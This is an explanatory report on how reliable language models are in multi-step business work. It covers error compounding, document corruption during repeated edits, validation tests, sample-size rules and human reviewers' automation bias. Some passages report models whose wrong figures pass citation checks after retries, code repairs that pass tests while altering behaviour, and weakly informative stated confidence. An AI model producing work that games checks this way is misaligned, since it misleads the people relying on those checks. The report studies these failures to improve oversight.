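Steps are independent if success at one doesn't change the odds at another, but often they aren't. Suppose the 2% of failures all come from cases with an unreadable scan, which spoils every step, while clean cases never fail. Then 98% of cases finish correctly, and the formula's estimate is far too low. In figures from Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon got 95.6% of questions right on a single try. If repeated tries were independent, it would get a question right four times out of four 84% of the time, but it did so 93.8% of the time, because it tends to fail the same questions each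 time. Failures across the four versions of a question were close to independent, since the model got all four right in 80.5% of groups and the formula predicts 77.4%. Repeating a question is therefore a weak test of a model's answer, and rewording it is a better one.

The formula is too optimistic when later steps are harder than the ones the company tested. By step 15, a model has a long history to keep track of. *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents on office documents, reports that performance falls substantially as tasks require more of this tracking. In *WordEval* (2026), even the strongest of eight systems for editing Word files scored lower when it had to combine several edits. The formula can also be too pessimistic, because a later step can repair an earlier mistake, though models missed most of the plausible wrong values in the *RITE* study.

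Checking the work between steps improves the result more than any of this. If the check catches 90% of errors at each step, and the model or a person corrects them, the error rate per step drops from 2% to 0.2% and a twenty-step process succeeds 96% of the time.

### Damage in long editing jobs

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured what happens when a model edits the same document many times without anyone checking it in between. The Microsoft researchers collected real documents from 52 occupations and wrote editing tasks that can be undone. In one, the model splits an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. Any difference from the original ledger is damage. After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models of spring 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4)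 had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

A typical round trip left the document nearly intact, but sometimes a single one wiped out 10% to 30% of it or more. These large failures account for about 80% of the total loss, so checking only the first few edits can miss most of the damage.

The same figures suggest that the risk of a large failure varied. GPT-5.4 had a large failure on the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If every later round trip had carried the same risk, 78% of runs would have had at least one large failure by the end, but only 55% did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation predicts 49%, and the actual figure was 38%. Some documents were probably much riskier than others, so it can help a company to find out which of its documents go wrong and keep those away from the model.

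Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, emphasizes that these results come from a stress test. Products with checks between steps can do better, and few people ask for ten edits and their reversals in a row. Giving four of the models basic tools for running code and handling files made their results slightly worse. But models have been improving fast. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. This report has no figures for models from late 2026.

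### Is it only pattern matching?

Many people explain failures like these by saying that a language model matches patterns and does not reason. They cite evidence going back to 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school maths problems and found that the models of the day did worse. Nezhurina and colleagues found that leading models failed a simple puzzle about how many sisters Alice's brother has. The argument is that a system that understood a problem would do just as well if the people in it had different names.

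*Humanity's First Exam* looks like the modern version of this evidence. The best five models got 96% to 98% of its questions right on one try. When a question counted only if a model got all four versions of it right on all four tries, they averaged 86%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. The test includes only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the average failure rate of about one in seven is not a good estimate for ordinary work.

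The results are better evidence of inconsistency than of pattern matching. Kelly and colleagues used a model to sort the wrong answers by cause, and attributed 73% to misreading a picture, such as miscounting overlapping objects. About 8% fell into a category that combines accepting a false premise with the error that pattern matching predicts, which is giving the textbook answer to a familiar puzzle after someone has changed a detail.

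Studdiford and Lupyan question whether pattern matching separates models from people. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. People get this right more often than the same problem with a painting in place of Chicago, although the logic is identical, and models make similar errors. People averaged 71% across such problems, against 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then interfered with parts of a model's network and found that the parts that respond to specific content were mainly responsible for its resemblance to people. They conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. The stronger models resembled people less, though, so the finding may have little bearing on the models companies now buy.

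The other side of the dispute points to mathematics. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model settled a problem that had been open since 1939, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down and give a fluid infinite speed. According to Scientific American, OpenAI certified the proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Nobody had written these proofs before, so it is hard to see how a model could have found them by repeating text it had seen.

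Both sides can be right about their evidence, since the same companies' models prove theorems and miscount coffee mugs. These examples measure different things, because a mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard any number of failed attempts, while a company that processes 1,000 cases a day uses the result of every attempt.

### How much a checker explains

This suggests that reliability depends more on having a checker than on whether the model "reasons". Suppose a model solves a problem on only 30% of tries, the tries are independent, and a perfect checker rejects every failure. After 20 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. Without the checker, a single try gives a wrong answer 70% of the time. With it, the model is more reliable than an unchecked model that gets each step right 98% of the time, which completes a chain of twenty steps correctly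 only 67% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* reports that, for each of the best five models, at least one of the 16 tries in a group was right in 100% of groups, while all 16 were right in 86%. A checker that could pick out a right answer would close that gap, if one existed for tasks like counting mugs.

The link-checking program that Rao and colleagues tested removed most of the dead links that three models produced, without changing the models themselves. But a checker can only choose among the answers it receives, so generating more of them won't help if none is right.

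The claim goes too far if it means that the model hardly matters. In *Humanity's First Exam*, which used no checker, the share of groups without a failure ranged from 19% for the weakest of the 18 models to 92% for the strongest. Increasing only the reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 97.5% on the mathematical questions. So for work that nobody can check, a better model makes a large difference, and so does more of what people call reasoning.

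Automatic checks during training may also make a model more reliable when nobody checks its work. Python code was the only kind of document that came through 20 unsupervised edits almost undamaged, with an average loss of less than 1%. Laban and colleagues note that models are strongest in fields where training can score results automatically. Code is one such field, because programs can be tested. If that explains the result, a model's reliability on unchecked work depends partly on whether similar tasks could be checked automatically during its training. Nobody has yet shown this directly.

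A checker also catches only the errors it tests for. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 code repairs in which leading models had rewritten far more than necessary. All had passed their tests, but 34.7% had changed something else about the program, such as its outputs or side effects. Even a proof checker, the strictest kind, confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so a person has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. When Claude produced a new result about the Riemann zeta function in August, two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work while another employee produced a Lean version with Claude.

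Few steps in a business process can be checked the way Lean checks a proof. Software can confirm that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, but not that the goods arrived. In the customer-identity procedure, a log can prove that the model ran every check, but someone still has to judge whether the model drew the right conclusion from the results.

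## Testing before release: what one good demonstration does not show

Most steps in a business process have no perfect checker, so a company needs to validate a system on cases with known answers before using it. A demonstration shows much less than this validation, because someone runs only one document through the tool in front of managers. If the answer is right, the project goes ahead.

### The same systems, tested twice

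*The Checking Problem*, a July 2026 study by the independent researcher Prerit Ahuja, put the same systems through both kinds of test. It used six document tasks from financial services and four models: a leading closed model, a cheaper closed one and two open-weight ones. Each model worked in three set-ups. In the plain set-up, it simply did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline if the document gave no answer. The third added a second pass, in which the model reread its output against the source and corrected it. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations of task, model and set-up three times.

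To pass the demonstration test, a configuration had to get everything right in one run on one case. Of the 72, 57 passed. The production test had four criteria:

- Accuracy: at least 99% of the scored elements, such as single fields, are right across all cases and runs.
- Reproducibility: the same input gives the same output every time.
- Groundedness: at least 95% of the cited passages occur in the source document.
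- Detectability: the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with a score of at least 0.70 on a measure explained below.

Only 32 configurations passed. Of the 25 that passed the demonstration and then failed, 22 were not accurate enough, 15 failed on detectability, 8 on reproducibility and 6 on groundedness, with some failing several criteria. Three were accurate enough and failed only because their output changed from run to run.

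| Task | Accuracy | Elements identical in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 12 fields from a fund document | 100% | 99.3% |
| Screen names against a list of 36, with near-misses | 98.3% | 100% |
| Reconcile a closing balance with 15–24 transactions | 79.9% | 90.6% |
| Put a client in the right category under EU investment rules | 88.9% | 96.9% |
| Summarise a long filing, with citations | 96.4% | Not measured |
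| Compare fees and terms across four filings | 88.1% | 53.3% |

No configuration passed the production test on either of the last two tasks, which used real public filings. All 32 passes came from the other four tasks, which used script-generated documents. Accuracy was also scored more leniently on the last two tasks, by checking only whether the cited passages and figures appeared in the filings. A summary could score well and still draw a wrong conclusion from a real passage.

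The models differed widely on reconciliation, which the average does not show. Three scored between 91.7% and 98.6%, while one of the open-weight models scored 31.9%. That model did about as well as chance at judging whether the balance reconciled, and much worse at finding the size of the discrepancy. A manager who asked it only the yes-or-no question could easily get a right answer. The same model scored 92.7% over all six tasks, so a company could not have seen the problem from its overall score either.

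### The same question on another day

Ahuja ran the models at temperature zero, the setting that turns off deliberate randomness, and some answers still varied. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) also found this at IBM, in *LLM Output Drift*. They ran finance tasks 16 times in each condition. Two small models gave identical output every time, while an open model with 120 billion parameters gave matching output in only 12.5% of runs. Even one changed word counted as a difference.

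Some of the variation between runs is outside the customer's control. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that the hidden instructions sent with a request may include the current date, and that the output stayed the same across runs when the researchers held that date fixed. The number of requests a server processes together and the type of chip can also change the output.

Sometimes the variation affects whether the answer is right. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, put 41 university statistics questions to OpenAI models 100 times each. On the hardest modelling questions, GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded in about half the runs. Newer models are much steadier, but small differences in accuracy still become large ones when every run has to succeed. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try,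 but 29 points behind on the stricter score, which requires a correct answer on every version and every try. On average across 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others.

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so reproducible output is not necessarily accurate. Reproducibility matters most to companies that must explain a decision to an auditor months later.

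### A real quotation behind a wrong figure

Groundedness in Ahuja's sense means only that the cited passage exists, so a grounded answer can still be wrong. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested ten small open models on 1,000 questions about the financial filings of US companies. The models had to give the page and quote the line containing the figure. Depending on the model and set-up, between 16 and 167 answers were wrong but passed every automatic check. When the models answered without retries or extra reasoning, 57% of these errors were in the scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions, and 30% were figures from the right line but the wrong period or column. Retrying after a failed check never reduced the number of such errors and increased it for four models, because a model can make a wrong figure pass by finding a line that contains it.

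Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the check would still miss any they made. A test of a system that reads figures should therefore score the unit and the period as well as the quotation.

### Whether the stated confidence is any use

The usual measure of detectability is the area under the curve, or AUC. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the chance that the right one has the higher stated confidence. Suppose a model gives three right answers, with confidence of 95%, 90% and 80%, and two wrong ones, with 85% and 60%. That makes six pairs. The right answer has the higher figure in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. (The curve itself shows, for each possible cut-off, what share of the right answers and what share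 of the wrong ones lie above it.)

A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it states 90% confidence for every answer and is right nine times in ten, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, and a reviewer learns nothing about which answers to check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Calibration improved noticeably over that period. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved on a customer-service test but not on GAIA, a test of general office-type tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

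*The Checking Problem* reports an average AUC of 0.63 with citations and confidence and 0.65 after self-checking, both below Ahuja's pass mark of 0.70. For summaries, the average was 0.52.

### How much a person still has to check

Review burden is the share of the output that someone must still inspect. Ahuja assumed that a reviewer checks the answers with the lowest confidence first and stops at a cut-off. He set the cut-off on half the cases, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of elements. He then applied it to the other half, much as a company would carry a cut-off from a pilot into live work.

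| Set-up | Share to review | Stayed within the 1% tolerance | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Without confidence figures, a reviewer has no basis for choosing which answers to skip, so every answer from the plain set-up needs review. Asking for citations and confidence roughly halved the review work, although the confidence figures were mediocre.

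The set-up with self-checking exceeded the tolerance in 4 of 20 configurations and the set-up without it in 3 of 20, although the abstract says only the self-checking set-up failed to stay within the tolerance. The paper doesn't explain why the counts are out of 20, when six tasks and four models make 24. On these figures, a company that copied the set-up without self-checking would have about a 15% chance of releasing more errors than it meant to.

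The saving from self-checking may also be an illusion. Ahuja calculated the smallest possible review burden for someone who knew in advance where the errors were. For the self-checking set-up it was 47%, but reviewers would have inspected only 44%, so in some configurations they were probably checking too little.

The plain set-up's perfect record also depends on reviewers catching every error in what they inspect. People miss some errors, as the next section shows, so the real error rates would be higher in all three rows.

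### Asking a model to check itself

Accuracy was higher with the self-checking set-up than with the plain one in 4 configurations and lower in 11. Chance could explain that difference, but there is no sign of a benefit, and responses took 2.3 times as long. Compared with the set-up that only asked for citations, the second pass did raise the share of cited passages that existed, from 93.3% to 95.2%.

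Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, explains how a second look can do harm. A model that reconsiders its answers repairs some wrong ones and spoils some right ones. If A is its accuracy at first, r the share of wrong answers it repairs and h the share of right answers it spoils, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1 - A)\,r - A\,h$$

If a model corrects 40% of its errors and spoils 3% of its right answers when revising its answers, then starting from 60% accuracy, it gains 16 points and loses 1.8. Starting from 95%, it has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so it gains 2 points, loses 2.85, and ends up less accurate.

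Zhang tested 29 open models on reading, arithmetic and cause-and-effect questions. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, but some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, went from 17% to 43% on school maths, even though it changed 19% of the answers it had got right. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports improvements across its tasks, most consistently where answers are easy to verify. A second pass is worth trying on work with explicit constraints, but a company should measure accuracy before and after the second pass on its own cases.

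### How far to trust these figures

*The Checking Problem* has one author, and its pass marks reflect that practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. Different pass marks would change the figure of 32. Four of the six tasks used tidy synthetic documents, without bad scans or inconsistent drafting, so real documents would probably widen the gap between the two tests. Six tasks are also too few to show how often pilots fail. The method is more useful, and any company can copy it with its own documents and pass marks.

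There is no official pass mark to use instead. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". A later NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out four stages by which an organisation can build its own tests. For large US banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced rules from 2011, but the new guidance excludes generative AI, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Patomak.

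### Choosing the cases

The test cases should come from the company's own recent work, because models may have seen public tests in training. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a well-known test for sorting scanned documents, found that 35.2% of the test pages had near-duplicates in the training set.

Software should draw the cases at random, since people tend to pick legible and typical ones. But rare types hardly appear in a random sample. If 2% of invoices are in a foreign currency, 300 random invoices will include about six of them. The company should add more of these and report their results separately, since accuracy can differ between types. In Nandula's test, the ten models averaged 79% on current figures from the main financial statements and 41% on figures that appeared in running text.

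Some test cases should have no answer in the document, to check whether the system declines to answer. Others should repeat a request in different words. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models are sensitive to rephrasing, and give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example of two requests that should have the same result. The team also needs to keep the cases it used for writing the model's instructions out of the final test, or the score will overstate how well the system works.

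### Fixing the answer key

A test scores the system against a key of correct answers, and a mistake in that key can get past every other check. In Ahuja's test, one client's figures fell below every legal threshold for a category, but the key put the client in that category anyway. Two models lost marks for being right, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja's software recalculated the statistics with separate code and traced every number in the paper, but neither check caught the error. The error was found only because one result looked implausible.

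Errors in the answer key are common in published tests. About 10.5% of the labels in RVL-CDIP are wrong. A model that scores 98.8% on it disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels, so it must be reproducing most of the wrong labels. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was higher on the clean tasks. Calibration was also better, because a wrong key makes a model that is confident and right look overconfident.

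One careful person isn't enough to write an answer key. Kelly and colleagues had four people each answer 315 simple questions with pen and paper, and 80.3% of the answers were right. A reviewer attributed nearly all the errors to the people rather than the questions. It is safer to have two people who know the work answer each case separately, without seeing the model's output, and a third settle any disagreement. If the first two each spend three minutes per case, 300 cases take them 30 hours in total.

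After the first run, the team should reread the cases where the system was highly confident but its answer differed from the answer key. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test on long documents, reports that errors in the key are concentrated in these cases. This check misses errors in the key that the system also made, so the team should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

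### How many cases

If a system's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean test rules out any error rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting it equal to 5% and solving gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 cases without an error support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with an operation, for samples of more than 30.

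A system that makes no errors in 20 test cases could still have an error rate of 14%. The usual error bar is misleading here because, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains, it shrinks to zero as the measured error rate approaches zero.

Insisting on zero errors also has a drawback. A system that really makes one error in 1,000 cases will still fail a 300-case test of that kind about a quarter of the time. It's better to collect more cases and allow for a few errors:

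| Errors found | Cases needed to claim under 5% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 95 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 126 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 155 | 775 | 7,750 |

Before the test starts, the company has to decide how many cases to run and how many errors to allow. If it keeps adding cases until the figures look good, the 95% no longer holds.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) states that the rule of three needs independent trials. Twelve fields from each of 25 contracts make 300 fields, but one bad scan can spoil all twelve. If errors cluster this way, the company has only 25 independent cases, and a test with no errors supports the claim that the error rate is below about 11%. Repeated runs of one case don't count as new cases either. Ahuja's 5,093 scored elements come to about 71 per configuration,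 or 24 if the three runs of each element count as one. Passing the 99% mark on so few elements is a good sign, but it does not establish a true accuracy of 99%.

Repeated runs show which cases get varying answers, and they need no extra work on the answer key. Three runs are few, since a case that fails one time in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three. The runs should also cover busy hours, because *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that testing only on quiet evenings can miss variation that appears when servers are under load.

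### When the model changes

A company that rents a model from a provider can't keep it indefinitely. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) comes from a business that has more than a dozen products using language models and has had to replace models roughly every 12 months.

A higher average score is weak evidence that a new model is safe to switch to. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 test items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the items got reliably worse, meaning that their success rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but barely changed when the marking forgave small departures from the required format. Such departures would hardly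 bother a person reading the answer, but they could break software that expects an exact format. The old and new models therefore need to be compared case by case, particularly on cases that the old one always got right.

Few software projects seem to do this. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes to open-source software after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew models. An estimated 82% of the switches came after the shutdown date, and only 4.5% of the developers' notes on the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Developers may test without saying so, and companies may be more careful than open-source projects. But a team that switches because its product has stopped working has little time to test.

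A provider may also change something without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. It attributes the failure to an unannounced change by the provider, though ordinary variation between runs could also have caused it. Rerunning 50 of the cases every week would help tell the two apart. If the error rate had risen from 1% to 10%, the weekly run would show about five errors instead of the usual one or none.

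## Having people check the output, and why they miss errors

Even a system that passes its tests makes some mistakes in daily use, and most companies expect a person to catch them. In a KPMG survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, nearly 60% of businesses planned to have employees validate every output of their AI agents. How well that works depends on how often people check and what share of the errors they catch when they do. The clerk's 70% catch rate in the invoice example was invented, and people in experiments often do worse.

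### How often people check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people, a representative sample of the US population. An open-ended question asked whether, why and how they check what AI gives them. Of 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Only 13% said they always check. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, but that kind of check misses plausible errors about things they don't know. About a quarter mentioned comparing the result with another source.

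The true figures are probably lower. Most people know that checking is the responsible answer, and the survey had just asked them how often AI makes mistakes and what kinds it makes. Some respondents also meant only that they read the answer through to see whether anything seemed off, not that they verified it.

Workers seem less careful when surveys ask about lapses. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that, in a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, 66% of those who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. KPMG (2025), whose Australian firm helps fund the research, puts the figure at 58% among US workers, 57% of whom admitted making mistakes in their work because of AI. These results are compatible with the 75%, because a person who usually checks but once didn't belongs in both groups. The fieldwork ran from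 November 2024 to January 2025 (TechInformed), so the answers concern much weaker models than today's.

Newer surveys mostly question managers. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports November research by the firm GWI in which 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Just under 40% had needed to redo work as a result, 35% had received customer complaints and 26% had lost money. The 56% is a share of leaders, not of decisions, so a leader whom AI misled once in 200 decisions counts the same as one whom it misleads every week. It also excludes mistakes that had not been discovered. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) describes a survey in which 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside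 the company.

In KPMG's latest quarterly survey of US organisations, from September 2026, 73% of leaders were confident they could manage AI risks at scale, up from 57% three months earlier. Over the same quarter, the share of organisations building, testing or deploying agents rose from 53% to 62%. KPMG asked leaders about budgets, dashboards and rules, so the survey can't show whether their employees check AI output. A company can find out by logging how often reviewers open the source document before they approve an answer.

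### What happens when people do check

Automation bias is people's tendency to favour a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence. It can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

The most detailed recent experiment with a language model comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer to each question. CORA is an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them. The physicians rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

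The share of right answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. The danger lay in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, and there the result depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
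| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was sensible to trust answers with a supporting citation, because they were right 93% of the time, compared with 66% for answers without one. But reviewers who do so have little protection against the 7% that are wrong. The bottom row covers only 48 cases, and the citations were not assigned at random, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been quicker to judge that a citation supported the assistant's answer. The experiment also had no group that took a second look without the assistant, and the assistant ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that newer models outperform.

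Reviewers caught fewer errors in a study closer to ordinary office review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors and omissions. At that rate, the clerk's check in the invoice example would be worth about $1, half its cost.

Experiments with other kinds of AI show that the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers count it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without software advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to one on the software's side of a 25% threshold. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 overturned a correct judgement, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.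 The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 7%, which is 38 out of 560, but the 560 include every case in which the software was right. Counted the same way, the dermatologists' rate would be only 3%, although they gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one.

The best-known older result, from Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, uses the stricter count. Experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly 82% of the time when the suggestion on their screen was right and 46% when it was wrong. The experiment didn't involve a language model, but it shows that experience reduces the problem without removing it.

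Adding a reviewer may also not improve on a good model's results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. However, doctors using AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. An average like that can hide two opposite failures, accepting the AI's wrong answers and rejecting its right ones. A reviewer who overrules right answers as often as wrong ones adds cost without improving accuracy.

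### Why errors get past a checker

Fluent text makes a reader less suspicious. People used to be able to judge a report partly by its surface, because someone who wrote clearly and used the right format and terms had usually done the work. de Fine Licht (2026), in *AI Workslop*, points out that a model can easily produce those signs. Models also hedge and explain their answers. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, argues that this gives the impression of an inner supervisor that would speak up if something were wrong, so the human supervisor relaxes.

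A checker also has no obvious point at which to stop, as Karen Feigh's comparison of making and checking showed, and stopping early can leave many errors. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, each faulty brief contained one planted defect, and the reviewer could look up a limited number of lines in the company's statements. With one lookup it caught 32% of the defects, compared with 15% for a random lookup. With three it caught 48%, and with nine, enough to check every line, it caught all of them. Lookups after the first caught fewer defects each, on average. The reviewer was a model, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about people, but a person who checks only the three most doubtful figures out of nine will also miss errors that look no more doubtful than the rest.

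As a model improves, its errors become rarer and the people checking its output pay less attention. If 4% of invoices are wrong and each check takes three minutes, a clerk comes across an error about every 75 minutes. At 0.2%, the clerk comes across one about every 25 hours, or more than three working days. Hallsworth summarises decades of research showing that people who supervise reliable machines come to trust them and then become complacent. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they used to check but had stopped because the answers were usually right.

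The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. A review screen also makes correction take extra work if approving needs one click and rejecting needs a form.

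Time pressure makes skimming rational. A clerk who must clear 300 invoices a day can't spend three minutes on each, even if the written procedure requires it, and she may bear only part of the loss from an error, as in the model by Huang and colleagues. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people skip independent checks especially when they have a lot on their minds. In the pathology experiment, time pressure left the frequency of automation bias at about 7%, but when the bias occurred, the experts' estimates were further from the truth than they were without time pressure.

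The hardest errors to catch are omissions. A lawyer can look up a false citation, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find a missing precedent is to redo the research that the tool was supposed to do. A test of AI review tools supports this. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten published psychology papers and ran several systems on them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

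### Tired checkers and work passed to colleagues

Oversight is tiring even when it goes well. Hallsworth describes a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers who use AI, in which a high degree of oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. Workers who could confidently hand over repetitive tasks felt better. The same article suggested that productivity may start to fall once someone uses four or more AI tools at once. Feigh, quoted by Wilkins, attributes the strain to people trying to regain authority over work they have partly handed over, while remaining responsible for the result.

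Hallsworth adds that having too little to do is just as bad as being overloaded. A compliance officer who waves through almost every transaction the software has already sorted gets bored and loses the skill that made her review useful. The same person can be overloaded in the morning and underused in the afternoon, so she may need less to review at one time and more to do at another.

When people don't check a model's output before passing it on, whoever receives it has to. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance the task needs. In a representative survey of US full-time desk workers by Liebscher and colleagues, which de Fine Licht cites, 52.5% admitted that some of the AI-generated work they had sent was unhelpful, poor in quality or done with little effort. Over the previous month, 37.6% had received such work, from an average of 2.2 colleagues, and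 estimated that they lost 3.3 hours to it.

Averaged over all workers, including those who received none, that comes to about 1.2 hours per worker per month. For a company of 10,000 people it is roughly 150,000 hours a year, or $9 million at $60 an hour. An earlier survey by BetterUp Labs and Stanford, which Lockey and Gillespie describe, also produced an estimate of $9 million a year for a company that size. Both estimates rely on recipients' memories and on their guess that AI wrote the work, so their agreement may make them look more reliable than they are. That guess is hard to make because 61% of the employees Lockey and Gillespie surveyed had avoided revealing when they used AI.

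A worker outside her field may be unable to see that a draft lacks substance, however long she spends on it, so these figures are not a measure of laziness. De Fine Licht therefore puts much of the responsibility on managers, who decide the workload, the deadlines, what the company rewards and who gets which task. *AI Debt* (2026) compares unchecked output to a loan that one person takes out and another repays. On this view, a company that measures only how fast employees produce drafts will record a gain when it has only moved work to another department.

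### People make mistakes without AI too

Checkers have never been perfect, and people also make plenty of errors when they work alone. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker over published AI research papers, and people confirmed 263 mistakes in a random sample of 60 papers, or more than four per paper. The papers probably contain more, since the checker found only 60% of the mistakes that researchers planted to test it. The dermatologists were wrong on 29% of questions alone and on 17% with the assistant.

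The reply is right that a company should compare checked model output with finished manual work. An imperfect check on a good model can leave fewer errors than manual work, as in the invoice example when the clerk catches 80% of the model's errors. But the remaining errors may be more harmful, because a clerk's slips tend to be scattered, while a model that misreads one supplier's layout may misread every invoice from that supplier. To make the comparison, a company also has to know what share of the model's errors its checkers catch.

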